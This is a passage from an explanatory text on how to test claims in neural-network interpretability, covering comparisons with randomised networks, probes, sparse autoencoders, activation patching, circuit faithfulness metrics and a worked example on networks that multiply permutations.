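A dated plan is also weaker evidence in interpretability than in a clinical trial. A trial can register its plan before the first patient arrives, but a public language model is already available to experiment on. A dated file shows when a researcher wrote the plan, but not whether they had already tried the experiment. Li and Sreedhar guarded against this by training 18 more models from new starting points and leaving them unexamined, with two predictions about them already on record. A case study like the Dallas one could do the same with a set of prompts that nobody has graphed yet.

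## Comparing the result with randomised networks

Keeping some prompts back stops researchers from fitting an explanation to the data that will test it, but it doesn't show how easily their method finds convincing explanations in a network that has learned nothing. To find that out, they can run a null comparison, which repeats the analysis where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, such as in a network with random weights.

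In a famous brain imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the task. A scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes, and the analysis tests each one, so some will look active by chance. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that he wanted the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to correct for the number of tests.

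Randomised neural networks are harder to deal with than the dead salmon because they respond to their inputs. The salmon's scan contained only noise, so a statistical correction was enough to remove the false positives.

### The procedure

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. Researchers first score their finding on the trained network, for example by how accurately a probe reads sentiment from its activity. They then keep the network's design, the data and the analysis, replace the weights with random numbers, and repeat everything, including the training of the probe. After doing this for B random networks, they calculate

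p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be as likely to rank first as any of the B randomised networks, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if it beats all 20, since a single tie raises p to 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for the multiple tests would need at least 239 random networks.

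The researcher also has to repeat every choice on the random networks. Someone who reports the best layer of the trained network must pick the best layer of each random one too. This is awkward for a case study because part of the analysis is a person looking for patterns. A researcher who spends a month on the trained network and an afternoon on the random one will probably find more in the trained one, whatever the networks contain.

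### Saliency maps

Saliency maps, which show what mattered in an image, became popular before anyone had properly compared them with maps from randomised networks. Most are made by calculating how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made maps for trained image classifiers and then randomised the weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input.

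The simplest maps, which show the raw sensitivity to each pixel, changed a great deal. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Such maps are useless for finding faults in a model because they would look almost the same if the model were broken.

For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar, as long as they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the decision. When they took that into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that anyone judging by eye would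 have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a neural network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos write that saliency methods "provided the answer we wanted to hear". They point out that people notice edges too, so a map that emphasises edges will seem right whatever the network is doing.

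*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a reply from 2021, showed that the test's result depends on the images. It used pictures containing more than one object, where only one of them determined the right answer. With these pictures, Guided BackProp highlighted the object that mattered to the trained network, and its maps for a random network looked different. When a picture has only one object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it, so similar maps don't prove that a method ignores the network and may mean only that the pictures were too easy.

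### Probes on a random BERT

Méloux and colleagues produced an equivalent of the dead salmon result with BERT, the 2018 language model in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found misleading neurons. They gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged its activity over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which this activity varied correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on better than chance.

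These two results probably have different causes. With a 5 per cent threshold, about one direction in twenty will pass by chance, as with the salmon. Chance is a poorer explanation for the probe's result, because the probe worked on new sentences. A random BERT still gives each word its own pattern of activity, so the average partly reflects which words a review used. A probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network encodes nothing about what "awful" means.

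For the corrected test, the researchers compared the trained BERT with 20 random ones using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A paper that compared BERT only with guessing would have reported strong evidence of sentiment in every layer.

Trained networks still beat randomised ones in some experiments. When probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline. In another experiment, the researchers probed the small language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised only the layers above. The final layers of the trained model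 did better than the randomised ones.

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have detected it. But a probe's accuracy on film reviews is poor evidence of what BERT learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. One version had the model's weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and a third was randomised similarly but kept the trained embeddings.

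They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for every feature. It then received pieces of text with certain tokens marked and used the label to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model, consistent with an earlier Anthropic study in which similar scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so its activity contained no consistent trace of the words, and scores fell to near chance. This control is the closest to the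 salmon study, and it shows that the labelling test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activity in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "trainers" has H = 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

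The labels did not show this difference. One feature in a randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The language model labelled this feature as nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A researcher who read only the label might think an untrained network had a concept of authority.

Why would random networks have such tidy features? Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may supply them. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active ingredients z, so that x = Dz, where the matrix D describes how they combine. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

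Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying the input by random weights changes how its features are mixed but keeps the same features, so an autoencoder may still be able to separate them. Real layers do more than multiply, and in toy experiments random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's features or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

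According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted their result but thought the automated labelling explained part of it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high labelling scores for a random GPT-2, but retraining the autoencoder from a different starting point did not reproduce the features. Checking whether a feature reappears after retraining is therefore a useful addition to the score.

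Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. This baseline is stricter because the activity comes from a trained network, so the comparison tests only whether the autoencoder's own learning adds anything. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts with a probe, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

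Some of the baselines were less random than these figures suggest. The best one for editing facts let each feature's direction move during training, provided its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Such a feature can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction it learns. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the model the researchers used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constraint leaves room for a lot of learning. When the researchers froze the directions, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

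Korznikov and colleagues had another reason to distrust the usual scores. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. In the more realistic version of the data, all four accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

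### What a failed comparison means

A feature for "trainers" in an untrained Pythia model detects a real difference in the network's activity when that word appears. A researcher who finds the same feature in the trained model can still correctly claim that the model's activity contains information about the word. But the feature is not evidence that training taught the model to represent the word.

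A trained model may still use a feature whose label scores no better than one from a randomised network. Both networks might have a feature for "Dallas" with an equally good label, but only the trained network's later layers can use it to reach "Austin". A score based on labels doesn't measure that difference.

Passing this test is also only modest evidence that an explanation is correct. Méloux and colleagues call the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar". Training changes a network in many ways, so a wrong explanation can easily fit the trained network better than a randomised network. The part-of-speech probes passed in BERT's middle layers, which suggests that training made part-of-speech information easier to read there, but this doesn't show whether BERT uses it.

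### Interventions on random networks

Interventions may avoid these problems, because a random network can't name state capitals and so has no answer to change. But this depends on how much freedom researchers have in choosing what to change.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs. They take the activity that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's intermediate values in the first run, copy it into the second, and check whether the output changes as it should under the algorithm. The Dallas swap has roughly this form. Researchers usually don't know where the network holds the value, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's activity so that the value has its own coordinates. A linear map can only do this in simple ways, such as rotation, but a non-linear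 map can itself be a neural network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts;
- no layer responds identically to two different inputs;
- at every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output;
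- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order;
- the network already performs the task correctly.

The last assumption excludes random networks, so Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally. They used the task from Mahale's study, in which a model must name the person in a sentence who receives something. The algorithm's intermediate value is the order in which the names occur. With non-linear maps, swaps in randomly initialised Pythia models gave the predicted answer 100 per cent of the time, although these models could not do the task. In a small random network that compared pairs of inputs, swaps with the best maps gave the predicted answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

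The high accuracy in random networks came from the map. A random network preserves enough information about the sentence for a powerful map to read off the order of the names and then write in whatever activity produces the right answer. Two results point to this explanation. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training, and linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

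That second result suggests allowing only linear maps. This helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. Suppose a model's activity has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The two are unrelated in English, but a linear map can still combine them, so that swapping "man" for "woman" appears to change the verb from singular to plural. The model then seems to follow a rule that the researchers made up. Sutter and colleagues found such false features in trained models, both in grammar and in two-digit addition.

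A comparison with random weights might not catch this, because an untrained model is unlikely to have a direction that controls verbs so neatly. Testing an invented rule on the same trained model is a better control. If the method finds the invented rule as easily as the proposed one, then finding the proposed rule is weak evidence for it.

The Dallas swap is less exposed to this problem, because Anthropic did not train its transcoder to make swaps succeed.

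### Choosing what to randomise

Each control removes something different, so researchers need to choose one that matches their claim.

| What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All the network's weights | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Do the later layers add anything to what the trained word vectors contain? |
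| The labels on the training data, before retraining the network | Does the finding depend on the true relationship between inputs and answers? |
| The labels given to a probe | Could the probe score this well by chance? |
| The input vector, each time a token appears | Can the method score well when the activity has no consistent trace of the words? |
| The chosen direction, replaced by a random one | Is this direction special, or would many others do? |
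| The proposed rule, replaced by an invented one | Does the method also find rules that the network doesn't follow? |

Shuffling the training labels is a less obvious form of randomisation than the others, because the network still learns something. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. The classifiers could only guess on new images, so they had memorised the labels. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network that had learned to read digits. This comparison tests whether an explanation depends on the network having learned the task rather than memorised examples, whereas a random-weights test only checks whether it depends on training at all.

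Random directions are easy to use but can be too weak a baseline. A model's activity varies far more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn evenly from the whole space will mostly miss the important ones. Mixtures of real features, or random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activity, are fairer comparisons. Even simple random directions can be informative, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed with random mixtures of BERT's neurons.

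For the Dallas swap, the most relevant control is a random change of similar size in the same model, like the one Zahedi and colleagues ran on Gemma. A randomised copy of the model would be more useful for testing the "Texas" label. Researchers could build attribution graphs for both versions and have people group the features without knowing which model each graph came from. People would probably find "Dallas" and "capital" groups in both graphs, because those words are in the prompt. The prompt doesn't contain "Texas", so if people also found a convincing "Texas" group in the randomised copy, the label would probably be coming from their own expectations.

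## Testing an explanation on new inputs and by intervention

Even if people found no "Texas" group in the randomised copy, the label could be wrong about the trained model. The features might respond to the whole American South, or respond to Texas but have no influence on the answer. Researchers test for the first error by using the label to predict the features' activity on new text, and for the second by changing that activity and measuring the effect on the output.

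### Predicting when a feature is active

A person or a language model can make these predictions, but the text must be new, meaning that nobody used it to write the label.

Suppose they test the label "Texas" on 1,000 new passages. The feature is active in 50 of them, strongly in 10 and weakly in 40. The judge picks out 40 passages and is right about 30. Precision is the share of the judge's picks in which the feature is active, and recall is the share of active passages that the judge picked:

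precision = 30 / 40 = 0.75

recall = 30 / 50 = 0.60

If the judge found all 10 strong passages, a researcher who tested only those would report perfect recall. A researcher who left out the passages where the feature is inactive would get perfect precision, because the judge could only pick passages where it is active.

The result also depends on which passages are tested. The judge wrongly picked 10 of the 950 inactive passages. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the same judge would wrongly pick about 0.5 inactive passages on average, and precision would rise to about 30/30.5, or 0.98, although the label is no better. Most features are inactive on most text, so a balanced test makes labels look more precise than they would be in use. The inactive passages should also include near misses, since passages about Oklahoma are harder to tell from passages about Texas than recipes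 are. The passages should come from several sources, because a BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song titles in one collection seemed to respond to something else in another.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a small test of recall on features that seemed to make Claude 3.5 Haiku say a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. The features tended to be narrower in larger transcoders. So a label like "say 'during'" can be accurate whenever the feature is active, even if the feature is inactive most of the times the model says "during".

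One cause of poor recall is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a feature for American cities can fail to activate on New York and Los Angeles. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend checking a feature's recall and then using interventions to test whether absorption explains the gaps.

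A high score is only limited evidence that a label is right. Van der Ben and colleagues found that which examples were randomly chosen could affect a score more than the autoencoder's design did, and Heap and colleagues got similar scores from trained and randomised networks. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They describe even their own interpretations as typically "much too coarse" to explain exactly when features are active. A low score on a fair sample is often more useful than a high one, because it means that either the label or the judge needs replacing.

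### Removing activity and replacing it

To test whether a model uses a component, researchers either remove the component's contribution (ablation) or replace its activity with activity from another prompt (activation patching).

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted version with three unrelated names. They then repeat the corrupted run with one component's activity copied from the clean run. The patching effect of component k is

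Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activity) − F(corrupted run)

Here F measures how well the model does the task. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A difference of 3.5 makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely as "John", since e³·⁵ ≈ 33. Suppose F is 3.5 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 2.1 after the patch. Patching the component has then restored 60 per cent of the difference.

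Restoring a component in a corrupted run tests whether its activity is sufficient to bring back the answer, given the rest of the model, while ablating it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two components can each supply the name "Mary" independently. Restoring either one brings back the answer, but removing either one changes nothing, because the other still works. A researcher who only ran ablations would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the model instead needs both components at once, removing either one loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so restoring one at a time would make both look useless.

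The result also depends on what replaces the removed activity. Setting the activity to zero removes all the information it carried, including information that later layers may rely on for any sentence. Setting it to its average over similar prompts removes only what varies between them, such as which name comes next, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

### The indirect-object circuit

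In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification, and other researchers, including Mahale, later adopted it as a standard test. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. They attributed this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, some turn attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

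When the researchers replaced the activity of every attention head outside the circuit with averages, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from its normal 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87 per cent of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in their own account. They removed all the name movers, which should have badly damaged performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over their function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, although some of them behave quite differently when the name movers are working.

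They then tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. If faithfulness were the only test, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, even though they knew it was incomplete.

To measure completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared what remained. The two behaved similarly when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the model's normal logit difference. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

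The account did better on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. Still, the explanation predicted a mistake that the model rarely makes on ordinary versions of the task.

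Researchers still use the circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because researchers can compare new findings with the published circuit. But the circuit is so well known that an AI system doing the research may appear to discover it while only recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's parts and cites head numbers from the literature.

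### A direction the model doesn't normally use

Researchers often try to find the direction in a component's activity that carries a piece of information by patching only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can go wrong.

They built a network with three internal units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

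0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network returns its input, which reaches the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect it but is zero for every input. Running the network on 1 gives unit values (1, 0, 1). We then patch in activity from a run on 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 on h₁ and 0 on h₂, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

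The patch worked perfectly by using a difference in a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate a normally inactive unit. A researcher who saw only that the patch worked might wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The heads that turn attention away from the repeated name mostly pass on its position, that is, whether it came first or second. The researchers trained a search method to find a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had changed places. They looked in an MLP layer, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured success as the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong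 name.

| What the researchers replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Activity along the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the unread part, and replacing all of the activity gives a similar result. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the unread part, and replacing all of the activity makes the model slightly *more* confident in the right name. If this layer normally carried the position, the full replacement should have transferred it.

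New inputs would not have exposed the problem, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested the directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that the search had not seen. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal dimensions but writes to only 768, so later components can't read a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such directions.

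Some cases of this kind may not be illusions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-unit network, a change of coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the real one. They also consider whether the MLP layer really contains two signals that cancel out, but find it implausible that this would happen in every layer where the search succeeds. Researchers can repeat the two comparisons in the table whenever a patch along one direction works. In *Position*, Lin and Liu say that authors should state their assumptions, including the underlying one here, that patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

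### What the 87 per cent measures

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared how seven earlier studies measured faithfulness and found that no two used the same method.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. In the version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis, Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit at the token positions the circuit specifies. The median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token position, and also when they substituted activity from another prompt rather than an average, though when they ablated connections, the difference between these two substitutes could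 have been due to chance.

The percentage also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75 + 150)/2, or 112.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower figure for their circuit.

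An average can also hide large errors in opposite directions. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. With the method held fixed, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct method, because the ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should set activity to zero if they want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and replace it with average values if they want to study why the model outputs one name rather than the other. The 87 per cent is therefore correct for one version of the question, but readers can compare it with another circuit's score only if the methods match.

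### Formal tests of the circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
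- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers have added.

Two circuits written by hand as programs and compiled into transformers passed all three tests, but the indirect-object circuit failed them all. Removing about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections had little effect on its faithfulness.

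These standards are demanding. A circuit that scored 1 per cent below the full model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because the test measures how often each scores higher. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the circuit with random ones, and found it significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent of the size of the full model. So the circuit contains much of what matters for the task, but it also includes some unnecessary parts and omits some relevant ones.

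They found that ablating the indirect-object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when they replaced activity with activity from corrupted prompts. This pattern disappeared when they set the activity to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### Agreement by construction

Anthropic's 2025 study has a different problem, because some of its interventions could hardly have failed. Suppose a graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B. If A's activity is 4 and the connection strength is 0.5, A contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to B. To test the arrow, the researchers might change A to −4 in the real model while holding the attention patterns fixed. B's input then falls by 8 × 0.5 = 4, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the arrow.

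Ameisen and colleagues write that direct effects like this are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The agreement is guaranteed if B reads its input at the layer where the intervention stops. The experiment can still test the chain of later effects. If A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, inhibiting A automatically weakens B, but it might not weaken C or make the word less likely.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways predictions can fail beyond that layer. Mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh a direct effect, or the chain of several steps may exist in the replacement model but not in Claude. They regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence because outputs are easy to interpret and the method doesn't fix them in advance. In the Dallas study, the drop in "Texas" activity after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" is therefore weaker evidence than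 the change in the capital the model named.

Ameisen and colleagues also made a broader check on their smaller research model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement may be automatic because the comparison includes direct effects. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

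### How hard to push

An output can also change simply because the intervention was strong enough. In a study of how the research model completes the acronym "NDAG", Ameisen and colleagues inhibited a group labelled "say _A", for an acronym with A as its second letter. Reversing the group's normal activity had only a minor effect on the answer, but the predicted effect appeared at five times that strength. They note that this group contains a single feature, while a similar group for the letter D contains six, so it would need a stronger intervention. That makes sense, but if researchers always increase the strength until they see the predicted effect, the prediction has little chance of failing.

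The same question arises with the Dallas swaps, where Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections for some replacements that were not American states. They suggest that the features for these replacements may fit less naturally into the circuit. Another possibility is that a large injection overrides the circuit. Any feature that slightly promotes a word may make the model output that word if researchers amplify it enough, whether or not the model normally uses the feature that way.

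Researchers can guard against this by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and testing it on another. They can also report the output at every strength they tried and apply the same strengths to unrelated features for comparison.

An intervention can produce an output that fits an explanation only by coincidence. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The answer ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such numbers. If they had run only the first experiment, they would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

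### Finding where the explanations disagree

An intervention is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the heads that detect the repeated name could pass on either the name itself, "John", or its position. Ablating them would hurt performance either way, so ablation couldn't show which explanation was right.

The researchers instead patched in activity from sentences where the position had changed. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they patched the heads that receive the signal. With sentences that had different names in the same positions, it fell by less than 8 per cent of that amount, so the heads were mostly passing on the position.

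A similar experiment could strengthen the Dallas result. The "California" features might make the model treat California as the state in question, or they might just promote words associated with California's government, including "Sacramento". Both explanations predict the answer Lindsey and colleagues got. A prompt asking for the *largest city* in the state containing Dallas could distinguish them. The same injection should produce "Los Angeles" if the first explanation is right, but would probably still favour "Sacramento" if the second is.

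Researchers can design such an experiment only after someone has thought of the rival explanation. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network, and it took a third study to find that both were partly right.

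## A worked example: three explanations of one small network

A dispute of this kind arose over a network with one hidden layer, which had learned a task that mathematicians understand completely. One team explained the network in terms of matrices. Another studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts its inputs into sets called cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the two accounts as apparently valid but inconsistent with each other. Jaburi was on a third team that found structure the first two had missed.

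### The task

The network learns to multiply permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out the first and then the second. If we start with ABCDE, swap the first two objects and then swap the second and third, we get BCADE. If we make the same swaps in the opposite order, we get CABDE, so the order matters. The 120 permutations form a group, because multiplying two of them always gives another and each one has an inverse that undoes it.

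The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output the product xy, which means y followed by x. Each permutation is represented by an arbitrary symbol, one of 120, that carries no information about what the permutation does, so the network has to learn the multiplication table from examples. The researchers train it on some of the 14,400 possible pairs, and it eventually gets nearly all the others right.

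Each hidden neuron has one number for every possible x and another for every possible y. It adds the two and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. The result then raises or lowers the score of each possible answer z:

score(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)] + bias(z)

Here lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are neuron i's two numbers, and uᵢ(z) is its effect on answer z. The network gives the answer with the highest score. This formula describes the whole network, so the dispute was only about what the numbers in it mean.

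### The matrix account

In mathematics, a representation assigns each permutation a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the product of their permutations. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. These matrices act on five points in four-dimensional space, all the same distance apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each matrix rearranges the points in the same way that its permutation rearranges the five objects.

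Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network translates x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer:

score(z) = trace of ρ(x) × ρ(y) × ρ(z⁻¹)

Here ρ is the translation into matrices, z⁻¹ is the inverse of z, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, which changes nothing and has the largest trace.

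They offered four kinds of evidence from their main network. First, its scores followed the predicted traces. Traces from the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, and test loss, a measure of error, fell by 70 per cent when the researchers kept only that part of the scores. Second, the same two representations accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights.

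The third came from the neurons. Of the 128, 119 used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign representation, and two were always off. The researchers could also recover the product's matrices from the neurons' activity. The part of that activity corresponding to the standard matrix for xy made up only about 11 per cent of the variation in the neurons using the standard representation, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to x or y alone made no difference.

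These results are impressive, and Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two network designs. But a neuron only adds two numbers and applies ReLU. The researchers explained how these operations could multiply one-by-one matrices, such as those of the sign representation. For larger matrices, they had good evidence that the product was present but no full explanation of how the neurons calculated it.

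### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and also noticed the representations. When they looked more closely at the neurons, they saw that individual neurons gave the same number for many of the 120 permutations.

Of the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 leave the last object where it is. Combining any two of these also leaves it there, so the 24 form a smaller group inside the larger one, called a subgroup. If we follow all 24 with the same extra permutation, we get a coset, which here is the set of permutations that move the last object to a particular place. There are five such cosets, one for each place, and together they contain all 120 permutations.

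The group has 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could check each neuron against all of them. They compared how much a neuron's numbers varied within cosets with how much they varied overall. Across 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, more than 99.2 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. For the vast majority, the ratio of within-coset to overall variation was below one in a million, far too small to be chance even with 156 subgroups to try.

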